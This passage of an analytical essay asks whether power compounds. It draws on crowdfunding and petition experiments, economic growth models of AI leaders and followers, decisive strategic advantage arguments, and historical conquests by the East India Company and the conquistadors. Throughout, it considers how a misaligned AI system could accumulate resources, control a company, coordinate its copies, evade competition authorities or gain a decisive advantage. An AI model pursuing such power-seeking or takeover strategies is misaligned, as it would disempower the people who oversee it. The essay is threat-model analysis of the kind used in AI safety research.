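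In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that chose independently, and inequality was greater when the site ranked the songs. A song's market share also varied more from one world to another than between random halves of that group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

However, Salganik and colleagues found that inequality stayed fairly stable as more people took part, and thought a larger experiment would probably have given similar results. This looks more like a Pólya urn, whose shares settle, than a market heading for monopoly. In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the experimenters showed people the songs' true popularity inverted. The false popularity became real for most songs, but the inversion did not hold for the market as a whole.

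In 2014, the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues tested cumulative advantage in field experiments on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the review site Epinions, Wikipedia and the petition site Change.org (Healy 2014, *Success Breeds Success up to a Point*). On Kickstarter, they gave money to 100 of 200 new projects that had no funding. Of the projects they helped, 70% later attracted other donations, compared with 39% of the rest (Gaskell, *Success breeds success with crowdfunding*).

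The team then found that larger gifts did not help proportionally more. Doubling the money given to a project, for example, did not double its success, according to *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014). Soong Moon Kang, one of the researchers, concluded that the initial boost was what mattered, and that help had much more effect on people who started with very little.

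Early success also raised a recipient's later success rate by a multiple that stayed roughly constant rather than growing, according to *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity*. The article describes a similar result for a European grant, where researchers who narrowly won later brought in funding at about twice the rate of those who narrowly missed. With a constant ratio, the gap in total success widens steadily, while a loop that compounded more strongly would make the ratio itself rise.

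In the petition experiment, the team added 12 signatures to 100 of 200 petitions, which then attracted 2.32 further signatures on average, compared with 1.74 for the others. This difference was not statistically significant, so van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) ran a larger test in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*. They posted 400 similar petitions about economic inequality and gave each one 5, 23, 41 or 59 initial signatures.

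Many later signatures came from people who signed several of the petitions. Excluding these people, petitions with 5 initial signatures gained 0.47 more on average, and those with 59 gained 0.81. The effect was real but tiny, since it took about 150 initial signatures to produce one extra. At that rate, the feedback fades almost immediately. Van de Rijt and colleagues point out that their experiment isolated the effect of seeing a larger number. Outside the experiment, popular petitions also reach more people, so the combined feedback could be much stronger.

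These experiments are good evidence that luck can produce lasting differences, but weak evidence that those differences grow faster over time. An important limit on applying them to AI systems is that a system seeking power could choose to invest its gains wherever they would bring in the most, which songs and petitions could not do.

### Increasing returns among AI companies

The AI industry has several features that Arthur associated with increasing returns. A company pays to train a model once and can then sell its use to any number of customers. It can learn from how people use the model when it builds the next one. Customers and investors have reason to back the company they expect to lead, which helps that company keep its lead.

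Other features make a monopoly less likely. Every answer a model produces uses compute, so serving more customers costs more, which limits the savings from size. Unlike a social network, a chatbot is useful even if none of a person's friends use it. Businesses can often replace one company's model with another's, because rival models accept the same kinds of written instructions. Some developers also publish models for others to download and run, which spares users the cost of training their own.

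ChatGPT gave OpenAI an early lead in customers, but Google and Anthropic also sell leading models. Arthur's model predicts this kind of shared market when customers have different preferences and a product's popularity adds only a limited amount to its value. A monopoly could still emerge later if one company pulled ahead in another way, such as by using its own AI systems to do research that its rivals can't match.

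A monopoly on AI would affect the risk from misaligned systems even if the company's owners kept all the profits. Copies of one model might do a large share of the world's work, and they would all share any flaw in its objectives. Lock-in would also make it more expensive to withdraw the model if people discovered the flaw. With several suppliers, customers could switch to another, although companies that train their models in similar ways might produce similar flaws.

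### How market leaders lose their position

Increasing returns have not always protected market leaders. In the Santa Fe Institute's examples of markets with increasing returns, Facebook overtook Myspace and Google overtook AltaVista, although both rivals had an early lead. Liebowitz and Margolis make a similar point about operating systems, where DOS replaced CP/M and Windows then replaced DOS.

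The Windows example also supports the opposite conclusion. Microsoft sold both DOS and Windows, so it kept its position while its technology changed. An AI system that could transfer its money, skills and contacts from one activity to the next might likewise outlast any particular advantage.

Governments can also break up dominant companies, as the US did with Standard Oil in 1911 and the telephone company AT&T in 1984. Lock-in has become a legal argument too. In the 1990s, opponents of a settlement between the US government and Microsoft cited the QWERTY story in a court submission. The judge refused to approve the settlement, but a higher court overruled him. However, competition authorities look for companies with large market shares, and might not notice an AI system that held modest positions in many markets under different names.

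Once a company has won an entire market, it can grow only as fast as that market does, unless it raises prices or enters other industries, where it may face strong competitors. A monopoly in one market is therefore weak evidence that power would keep compounding across an economy.

### Why political power may compound more strongly

Pierson's comparison of economics and politics relies largely on the fact that a company can dominate a market without controlling the people in it. Workers who dislike their boss can look for another job, and customers can often buy from someone else, but people who dislike a law still have to obey it, and leaving the country is usually impractical. Many political contests are also winner-take-all. For example, a candidate who comes second in an election may get nothing.

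Political authority can reinforce itself directly because the people who make the rules can change them in ways that increase their own power. A small initial advantage may therefore become very large. Pierson adds that the weaker side may eventually stop resisting because it expects to lose. Open conflict then disappears, and the imbalance becomes harder for outsiders to see.

Politics also has fewer ways of correcting mistakes than markets do. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that investors will support a better product through its early losses if they can profit from it later, which makes harmful lock-in rare in markets. Pierson accepts that this argument has considerable merit for companies choosing products. But nobody can patent a better constitution or raise venture capital for one. Voters also find it hard to judge which policies caused which results, and many political institutions are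 designed to be hard to change.

Pierson's evidence shows that political organisations last a long time and can keep a large membership, but it does not show that their power compounds. He cites Theda Skocpol's research on American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population, or half that share for single-sex groups. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least five decades and 10 were still above it about a century or more after their founding.

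Political gains can also provoke opposition. Pierson notes that, under a broader definition of path dependence, an event may matter because it causes a reaction in the opposite direction. He sets such cases aside to focus on self-reinforcing ones, so his article gives little indication of how often each occurs.

A misaligned AI system would start without legal authority, so it would have to work through people who had it or persuade them to hand it over. If it succeeded, the difficulty of changing political institutions would help it keep what it had gained. Until then, the same difficulty would hinder it, because laws that reserve decisions for humans would be hard to repeal.

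## When a leader pulls away from its rivals and when they catch up

An AI system could grow quickly without disempowering anyone. If it doubles its money and hardware every year, and the companies and governments around it double theirs too, it becomes much richer but its share of the total stays the same. To disempower humans by accumulating resources, it would have to keep growing faster than everyone else.

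### How shares change as everyone grows

Suppose two parties follow the basic growth equation with the same speed constant, k, and the same returns exponent, r, and neither affects the other. If r is 1, both grow at the same percentage rate and their shares never change. If r is below 1, the smaller party grows faster in percentage terms and gradually catches up. If r is above 1, the larger party grows faster in percentage terms and its share keeps rising.

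The table shows an example with r = 2 and k = 0.01 a year.

| Years | Larger party | Smaller party | Larger party's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 1.65 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, applies the same equation to whole countries. In recent history, national economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If the US economy is eight times the size of the UK's and both keep growing at the same rate, the US economy will still be eight times the size a century later.

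Davidson thinks this could change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do all human work, including physical work. Countries could then turn their output into more labour, which would produce more output, and growth would speed up. An initial lead would widen by itself, and the leading country might eventually produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

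### Why trade raises the bar to half the world economy

In the equation, each country's growth depends only on its own output, but countries that trade with each other also benefit from each other's growth. Davidson therefore treats the trading bloc as the relevant unit. The US produces about 25% of world output. If it tried to outgrow everyone else alone, the other countries, with 75% of output, could trade among themselves and grow faster. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest by cutting them off.

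Davidson considers it plausible that a country leading in AI could come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share of world output increased eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar gain from AI would take the US share to about 70%. The US and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

Cutting off trade would also be expensive, because no country makes everything it needs. The US, for example, would have to work out how to build the chip-printing machines made by the Dutch company ASML. But if cutting off trade reduced every country's output by two-thirds, a country that had more than half of the total would still have more than half, and would still grow faster than the rest. Davidson thinks such a country could threaten to cut off trade in order to negotiate favourable terms, or could withdraw from trade gradually.

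A bloc that did this would set a dangerous precedent for its own members. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the 51. He thinks a single government could prevent such a split in its own country, and a shared ideology might hold a bloc together. Copies of one AI system with identical goals would have even less reason to turn on each other.

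### Why accelerating growth favours whoever is already large

Faster-than-exponential growth puts a small rogue system at a disadvantage, although arguments about AI usually treat it as the frightening case. Suppose r is 2 and the system has a millionth of the resources of the rest of the world, whose members trade with each other. If it used its resources equally well, its percentage growth rate would be a millionth of theirs. To grow faster, it would have to be more than a million times as productive with each unit of resources.

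A small system would need a much smaller advantage to catch up if growth were exponential. If its resources doubled every year while the world economy grew by 3% a year, a system that started with a millionth of the world's resources would match the world's total in about 21 years. It would be hard to keep up that pace for two decades while rivals copied its methods and suppliers ran short of hardware.

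In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano similarly argues that a small group with better technology will usually still do research more slowly than the rest of the world, so larger groups overtake it. He estimates that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to compete with everyone else, which he considers conceivable but unlikely.

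Christiano allows for one exception. If the relative value of resources changed abruptly, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might find itself with 90%. This might happen if the capacity to do AI research went from a small part of the economy to nearly all of it before anyone had prepared. A commenter on the guide objected that a project doesn't need to outproduce the world, since it could steal wealth faster than the world creates it. Christiano replied that AI looks better suited to productive work than to war, and that governments would be more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than to let it plunder theirs.

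A misaligned system could avoid the disadvantages of being small by taking control of something large. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, points out that the developers might give it that control themselves. Competitive pressure could lead a company to let an AI system run its business. The system could also be in control without formal authority if its advice had always been right and no employee wanted to risk their job by ignoring it.

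Davidson examines whether one company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, which would give it almost all of the world's cognitive labour. It would then have to convert that labour into factories, machines and other physical capital before a rival caught up. The world has about $400 trillion of such capital. If the company acquired $1 trillion of it and then doubled its holdings every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months.

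He estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. At that speed the company would need more than eight years, even if nobody else's capital grew. He has since added that faster doubling looks more plausible if AI systems first rapidly improve their own software. Governments would also have strong national security reasons to intervene. He considers the whole scenario unlikely but surprisingly plausible.

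A misaligned system that ran such a company would have an advantage over human leaders, because its copies could act together without bargaining or leaking secrets. This depends on the copies sharing goals that go beyond the task each one is doing. Grace notes that a very capable AI might have no strategic advantage if different people controlled its copies.

### Diffusion

Davidson's main doubt about his own argument is diffusion, the spread of a leader's technology to rivals through trade, copying or theft. Countries behind the leader can copy discoveries that the leader had to make itself. This helped Japan and China grow much faster than the US for long periods in the twentieth century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model in 2025 by copying and improving on American training techniques. Davidson thinks even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph showing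 how performance improved with more computing, made similar systems much easier to build.

Davidson also gives an economic reason to expect diffusion. If American companies had abundant AI labour, they would profit most by combining it with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. AI systems might direct German workers in German factories to build improved robots, which would build more robots in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales. Davidson thinks blocking them would require a large, coordinated effort, perhaps by a group that had seized power or by an alliance that wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries.

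*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a simple model to study what would happen if the leading country paused its AI development and its rival did not. The rival advances through its own research and by copying, which closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month. In Gan's example, a rival that starts six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from copying. Copying slows as the gap closes, so the rival still needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. Gan fitted these figures to the judgements of scenario writers at the AI Futures Project, so they illustrate the mechanism and don't measure real diffusion.

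If the leader's own research is faster than the rival's by a constant amount, the gap widens until the rival copies as much each month as the leader gains from its faster research, and then stays the same size. The gap keeps growing only if a larger gap also increases the leader's advantage, and does so by more than copying removes. Suppose this feedback widens the gap by 20% a year while copying narrows it by 30%. The gap then shrinks by about 10% a year. If the two figures are reversed, it grows by about 10% a year.

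The competition between the US and China gives some evidence about this balance. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that the US had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024 compared with China's $9.3 billion. These advantages had not produced a lasting gap in capability by late 2026, when the best openly available Chinese models were some months behind the leading American ones. But humans did most of the research over this period, so this competition provides little evidence of what would happen if AI systems took over the work.

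How quickly a leader's technology spread to rivals would depend on whether humans or AI systems were copying it. If the leader's AI systems made ten years' progress in one year, human engineers who needed a year to take apart and reproduce each product would fall further behind. Rivals with AI systems nearly as good as the leader's could also copy faster.

The spread of discoveries between organisations can also speed up overall progress. Burtsev finds that AI research across many organisations can become self-amplifying when they share improvements, even if no single organisation's research would be self-amplifying alone. A misaligned system that kept its discoveries secret could still use what others published, but rivals who shared with each other might together progress faster than it did.

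Even a very large lead might not last, because the leader would eventually approach the limits of technology and slower countries could then catch up. Davidson suggests the leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources that nobody yet owns. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, so whoever controlled the rest of it would hold nearly all the energy in the solar system.

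### A model of gaps between a leader and a follower

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, sets out conditions under which early leads in AGI grow or fade. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that keeps widening by itself until no policy the follower adopts can restore the balance. The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them: how good their AI technology is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on.

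Each gap tends to close as the follower copies, adopts and invests. But the gaps also widen each other. Using AI more widely provides experience that improves the technology, and better technology encourages wider use. Wider use and better technology together raise the leader's income, which pays for more hardware. A shortage of hardware limits how widely the leader can use its AI.

When hardware is plentiful, only two equations matter. Let T be the technology gap and D the gap in use, after any initial head start has ended:

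yearly change in T = m × D − u × T

yearly change in D = n × T − v × D

Here u and v are the rates at which the two gaps close by themselves, m is how strongly wider use improves technology, and n is how strongly better technology widens use. If v is positive, as Sytsma assumes, a lead grows whenever m × n is greater than u × v.

In one of Sytsma's example cases, a "development flywheel" (simplified here by leaving out hardware limits), the leader pulls away. Without feedback, both gaps would close at a rate of 0.2 a year, but each gap also widens the other, with a feedback strength of 0.9. The product of the feedbacks is 0.81, far above 0.04, the product of the closing rates. If the two gaps are equal, each grows by 0.9 times the other's size every year and shrinks by 0.2 times its own, so both grow at a rate of 0.7 a year and double in about one year.

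The gaps in this model are logarithms of the ratio between leader and follower, so doubling a gap means squaring the ratio. A ratio of 2 would grow to 4 after one year, 16 after two and 256 after three, even though the technology gap would close on its own.

In the "scaling wall" case, both gaps close at a rate of 0.25 a year, and the feedbacks are only 0.05 and 0.1. The product of the feedbacks is 0.005, well below the product of the closing rates, 0.0625, so the lead fades. Once the system settles into a steady pattern, the gaps shrink at a rate of about 0.18 a year, halving about every four years. A fourfold lead would become twofold after four years and about 1.4-fold after eight.

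Hardware shortages slow divergence but don't necessarily prevent it. Sytsma's full version of the flywheel case limits hardware and has the leader invest part of its extra income in more machines. With his values, the gaps eventually double about every 4.5 years. The follower can't catch up because its lower income leaves it less to spend on the hardware both economies need. In the model, slow investment in other kinds of capital delays the growth of income gaps but can't make a diverging system converge when hardware is plentiful.

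### What the simulations show

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, giving the leader a head start of between 3 and 24 months. In about 20% of them, the two economies converged. In about half, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's by year 20. The length of the head start barely affected whether the economies converged, but longer head starts led to larger gaps.

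Of the 2,024 simulations with a hundredfold income gap, 96% had a technology gap that widened by itself. Sytsma calls this an intelligence-explosion dynamic, which corresponds to a negative u in the equation for T. The remaining 4% reached a hundredfold gap through experience and investment alone, and generally took longer.

The 80% chance of divergence partly reflects the ranges Sytsma chose. The technology gap's own growth rate was drawn uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50 a year, so it was positive in about 62% of simulations. A positive rate always leads to divergence in this model, so fewer than half of the remaining simulations would have diverged.

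Sytsma's upper limit of 0.50 depends on an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months. He also assumes that automating research makes this four times faster, that half of software progress matters for the whole economy, and that a quarter of the resulting advantage survives copying. He had no data for the two feedbacks, m and n, and drew their values from between 0 and 1. That range favours divergence, because with plentiful hardware and typical closing rates, a value of 0.2 for each is enough to make a lead grow.

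The simulations are therefore better evidence about which mechanisms matter than about how likely divergence is. They show that a leader can pull away without an intelligence explosion, but this is much rarer and slower under Sytsma's assumptions.

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could stop a leader that was pulling away. In the simulations that ended in a hundredfold gap, he introduced policies when the leader's income reached five times the follower's. One package, full-stack denial, restricted the leader's access to hardware, slowed its research and weakened the benefits of wider use. Another, ecosystem containment, limited how widely the leader could use its AI in other countries.

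| Strong policy, introduced at a fivefold gap | Hundredfold gaps prevented where technology reinforced itself | Hundredfold gaps prevented in the other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The size of the policies explains the difference. Strong denial reduces the technology gap's own growth rate by 0.06 a year. If the gap was closing by itself, this and the other restrictions were usually enough to push the system back towards convergence. But a gap growing at 0.3 a year would still grow at 0.24. Acting earlier helped, and strong denial prevented about a quarter of hundredfold gaps in the self-reinforcing cases if it began when the gap was small. These results depend on the policy strengths Sytsma assumed, and a government that could shut down the leader's data centres would have a much larger effect. The 92.8% figure also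 comes from only about 80 simulations.

Sytsma assumes in his model that AI systems do what their operators intend and remain under human oversight, and he leaves out military action and alliances. The equations could still describe a contest between a misaligned system, with everything it controls, as leader and everyone else as follower. But they widen the gap whichever side is ahead. A rogue system with a millionth of the world's resources would start as the follower, and the feedbacks would make it fall further behind. A system that already ran the leading economy's AI infrastructure would start as the leader, and denial would require people to cut off their own machines.

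### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages sufficient to allow complete world domination. Sytsma's economic version does not require military superiority, and he leaves open whether a country with such an economic advantage could dominate others politically.

According to Grace's summary, Bostrom argued that a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage if it got far enough ahead of its rivals, and that faster progress would make this more likely. Leading projects in other fields have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of their closest rivals. If AI capability grew very quickly, a rival that began its own rapid growth before the leader had finished might still be far weaker when the leader reached superintelligence.

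*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the investor and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, because those months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI far beyond human ability. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might dominate an opponent with today's systems, but not necessarily one whose AI was only slightly behind. The paper adds that catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because followers can learn from the leader's models. Nations that feared being left behind might also turn to sabotage or military strikes.

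The dispute is mainly about whether gradual progress could give the leader a decisive advantage, since both sides could accept that a sudden leap would. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that gradual progress could, even if AI progress resembled the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over the world in that case.

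His argument begins with military history. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thinks that at several points in the past 300 years the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. If progress were 10 times faster, a three-year lead would be worth as much as those 30 years, and if it were 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be.

He then argues that a project could build up such a lead without innovating faster than everyone else combined. Suppose the leader makes 12 innovations a year and keeps them all secret, while each of five rivals makes 10 and publishes half. After a year the leader can use its own 12 and the 25 its rivals have published, 37 in total. Each rival can use only 30, even though the five together made 50. The leader's advantage grows by seven innovations a year, and would grow faster if having more innovations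 made it easier to produce new ones.

If the rivals instead shared all their innovations with each other and published none, they would have 50 and the leader 12. Kokotajlo thinks this would be difficult, because AI research depends heavily on talented people talking face to face. He also expects leaks to remain slow. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the US to build an atomic bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology secret, but he attributes this to secrets being harder to keep across a whole economy than within a single project.

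In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later said that an important part of his argument was wrong because he had confused leads in ideas with leads in time. If a company is a year ahead when progress speeds up tenfold, its lead is still only a year's worth of progress at the old pace, which rivals working at the new pace could cover in about five weeks. A decisive lead would therefore have to build up mostly during the acceleration. For that to happen, the leader's advantage must grow faster than diffusion erodes it, which is the condition Sytsma's model is meant to capture.

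Kokotajlo also noted that small groups have often gained control of much larger ones, as some conquerors did, which would make economic size a poor guide to the outcome. Sotala (2016) argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that an AI system may need only a modest lead in one crucial ability, such as biological warfare, to gain a decisive advantage if attack is easier than defence in that area. Rapid growth in intelligence would make a decisive advantage more likely, but wouldn't be necessary.

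The attacker would also have to survive the damage it caused. A system that destroyed human society while relying on power stations run by humans would soon lose its electricity. Sotala concludes that the attacker would need to be able to rebuild as well as attack, and would have more reason for restraint the more it depended on the same economy as its opponents. An AI system that needed people to make its chips and maintain its data centres would face this constraint until robots could replace those people.

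Sotala's 2018 article introduces major strategic advantage, a lower threshold than the ability to take over the world. A system reaches it when it can cause a global catastrophe that kills at least ten million people. Such a catastrophe would not by itself disempower humanity, but it could weaken institutions and make it harder for governments to cooperate against the next system that escaped control.

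## Conquests and empires in which power compounded or was checked

A conqueror grows by taking other people's resources. Each success can strengthen the conqueror and weaken its rivals, so conquest can compound even when the economy is not growing. The English East India Company began in 1600 as a group of merchants with a royal charter to trade with Asia. By the mid-1850s it governed two thirds of the Indian subcontinent, according to the National Army Museum.

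### How the East India Company turned revenue into conquest

The East India Company kept soldiers to guard its trading posts and paid for them with profits from trade. In 1757 it fought the ruler of Bengal at Plassey. *Rethinking the Origins of British India* (Roy, 2010) puts the Company's force at 3,000 and the Bengal army at 50,000. The Company won largely because it had made a secret deal with Mir Jafar, a Bengal commander, who held his troops back and then became ruler himself. The Company won another victory in 1764, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor, who by then had little real power, granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal. It used the taxes to pay for more soldiers, who won more territory to tax.

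| Period | Company's yearly revenue | Company's soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| 1757–64 | £3 million (1764) | 3,000 (at Plassey, 1757) |
| 1779 | no figure | 35,000 (at Wadgaon) |
| 1800–08 | £8 million (1800) | 153,000 (1808) |
| 1818–32 | £13 million (1818) | 130,000 (1832) |
| 1853 | £21 million | no figure |

Roy's army figures exaggerate the growth, because the first two come from single battles and the last two count the whole standing army. The revenue figures are easier to compare. Revenue rose by about 2.7% a year from 1764 to 1818, doubling roughly every 26 years, and by about 1.4% a year from 1818 to 1853. Four dates give only a rough picture, but revenue seems to have grown exponentially at first and more slowly later.

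Even at this modest pace, the Company widened its lead over its rivals because they were shrinking. It collected between 28% and 36% of all state revenue in India in 1800 and 62% in 1853.

Indian rulers spent about the same share of their revenue on war as the East India Company did. The Peshwa, a leading ruler among the Marathas of western India, spent about 80% on his military around 1780, and the Company spent 81% in 1796–97. But many Indian rulers paid their commanders with land or the right to collect taxes, so each war left them with less revenue for the next. The Peshwa's revenue fell from £4 million in 1765 to £1.6 million shortly before the Company took over his territory.

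The Company kept much tighter control of its taxes. By 1793 it had given Bengal's landlords property rights they could sell, and it auctioned the estates of those who failed to pay. Higher revenue also let it borrow more. Its debt rose from 120% of yearly revenue in 1793 to more than 300% in 1809, and it raised 90% of its war finance in India.

Geography also helped the Company. Bengal produced about £52 of revenue per square mile in 1795, compared with £33 in the Peshwa's territory in 1800. The Company's later conquests were often poorer. Punjab, which it annexed in 1849, produced only £12 per square mile in 1853, while the Bengal region produced £72. The Company had taken some of the richest land first, which may have slowed its later growth.

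### Why Britain was slow to control the Company

The Company's directors and shareholders were in London, and a letter to India took about six months by sea. Officers in India could start and finish a war before a reply arrived. They could also profit personally from war. Robert Clive, who commanded the Company's force at Plassey, received £234,000 from the new ruler of Bengal.

Roy cites the historian P.J. Marshall, who found that the British political mainstream condemned conquest in India for at least 30 years after Plassey. The mainstream saw territorial expansion as contrary to a trading company's interests, but its disapproval did little to stop it.

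Parliament stepped in decisively only when the Company ran out of money. A famine in 1770 killed millions in Bengal and wiped out some of the Company's early revenue gains, while its military costs stayed high. In 1772 it could not pay its debts and asked the government for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act of 1773, which created a governor-general and council for Bengal and made the directors share their correspondence about India with ministers.

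An Act of 1784 set up a government board to supervise the Company and declared that conquest in India was against the nation's wishes. The Company nevertheless defeated Mysore and the Marathas over the next 34 years. Acts of 1813 and 1833 ended its trading monopolies, which left it governing territory without trading.

Parliament had a financial interest in the empire it was supposed to restrain, because the Company had agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year from 1767. Bérubé (2020), in *The East India Company, British Fiscal-Militarism and Violence in India, 1765-1788*, argues that Parliament's reforms of the Company's finances and army helped to consolidate British rule. The reforms changed who directed the empire but did not reverse the conquests.

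In 1857 many of the Company's Indian soldiers rebelled. British forces defeated them, and in 1858, 101 years after Plassey, Parliament transferred the Company's territories and army to the Crown. British rule in India continued until 1947.

### How small forces defeated empires

The East India Company took a century to conquer most of India. Kokotajlo has used much faster conquests to challenge the view that an AI system would need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. He has also argued that a gradual AI takeoff could still produce a decisive strategic advantage.

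The Spanish commander Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. Cortés took its emperor hostage, defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and recruited the survivors. In 1521 he captured the capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured its emperor, and ruled through him and later through puppet emperors. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about 1,000 Portuguese soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513. Some of his opponents had more cannons than he did.

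Kokotajlo attributes these victories to somewhat better technology combined with more experience of conquest and diplomacy. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes each victory as bringing allies for the next battle. A force of 500 people that triples after every victory has more than 120,000 after five. It needs only enough of an advantage to win the next battle, because it never has to beat everyone at once.

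The same arithmetic shows that the process is fragile, because if the force has an 80% chance of winning each battle, it has only a 33% chance of winning five in a row. Kokotajlo acknowledges that Cortés's men came close to destruction several times. He roughly estimates that about six to twelve other Spanish parties wandered around the Americas, found little and died. In response to the charge of cherry-picking, he argues that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so there were few comparable targets left for others to fail against. A low success rate would also be less reassuring for AI if thousands of systems could try.

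A common objection to his argument is that disease made the conquests possible. Europeans brought smallpox and other illnesses to which people in the Americas had no immunity, and an epidemic had already struck the Incas when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés was well into his campaign, that it also killed his allies, and that it played no part in Afonso's success. He concedes that it may have helped the Spanish dominate their allies afterwards. If disease was essential, the lesson would be only that a small force can take over a society already in chaos.

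Perhaps 99% of the army that captured the Aztec capital was not Spanish. Many of these soldiers came from peoples such as the Tlaxcalans, who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, so Cortés was partly joining an existing conflict. A commenter on the talk adds that the Spanish at first left most local rulers and tax systems in place, in some areas replacing only the Aztecs at the top, and took much longer to establish direct control.

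Jason Sharman's *Myths of military revolution* reaches a similar conclusion about European expansion before the Industrial Revolution. European expeditions lacked the features that historians usually credit for Europe's military superiority, and they relied on local support and on deference to powerful Asian and African states. This weakens the case that a modest technological lead is enough for conquest, but it supports Kokotajlo's claim that diplomacy can make a small force more powerful, since the Spanish still ended up ruling their former allies.

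Spain and Portugal also sent the conquerors reinforcements, and Kokotajlo accepts that claiming to represent a great king may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro their first meetings with emperors. He points out that neither country committed anything close to its full strength. Still, a force of 500 backed by a kingdom is different from one acting alone, and a rogue AI system might have no such backing.

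### Why rivals often fail to stop a rising power

Coalitions can defeat a conqueror before it becomes too strong, as they did with Napoleon and Nazi Germany. According to balance-of-power theory, when one state threatens to dominate a group, the others normally form alliances or strengthen themselves until the threat recedes. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz wrote that dominance had led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate".

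Most of the evidence for this theory came from modern Europe. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examines much older groups of states to see whether the theory applied elsewhere. The case studies, which also appear in the book *The Balance of Power in World History* (edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), cover the Assyrian and Roman empires, ancient India and China, Greece and Persia, the Americas before and during European conquest, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

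One state repeatedly came to dominate. *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008), a reader's summary of the book, reports that balancing played a role only about half the time. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009) describes a review essay by the same author, which concludes that strong versions of the theory cannot survive the evidence, though a weak version might. States therefore often oppose a rising power, but not reliably.

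Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why threatened states may fail to unite against a conqueror. One is that stopping the conqueror benefits all of them, including those that contribute nothing. Suppose five states would each lose 20 if a conqueror won, and each state that joins a coalition gives up 3 but lowers the conqueror's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. Joining reduces a state's own expected loss by only 2, so it stays out, even though joining would reduce the five states' combined expected loss by 10.

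States may also join the conqueror for a share of the gains, or submit to avoid destruction. They can be unsure which rival is most dangerous, and opposing one may help another. A conqueror can exploit this by making separate deals with its enemies.

Several of these failures occurred in India. In 1761 Afghan, Awadh and Rohilla forces defeated the Marathas, then the strongest power in the region. This checked the Marathas but also gave the East India Company more room to expand. In 1799 the Company defeated Tipu Sultan, the ruler of Mysore, and the Marathas and the ruler of Hyderabad took shares of his territory. The Company then fought the Marathas in 1803 and 1817 and annexed much of their land.

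A state can try to match a rising power by copying its methods, but the reforms often threaten powerful people within it. Tipu Sultan tried to bring Mysore's taxes under central control, as the East India Company had done in Bengal. Roy argues that the officials carrying out his rules had their own entrenched rights in the villages and worked against him.

These cases may understate how well balancing works today. Kaufman and colleagues studied mostly farming societies, in which land was the main source of power and news travelled slowly. Walt (2026) argues in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* that the theory explains how countries have reacted to Donald Trump's threats. But such reactions fall far short of stopping a state already expanding by force.

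### When conquered territory pays

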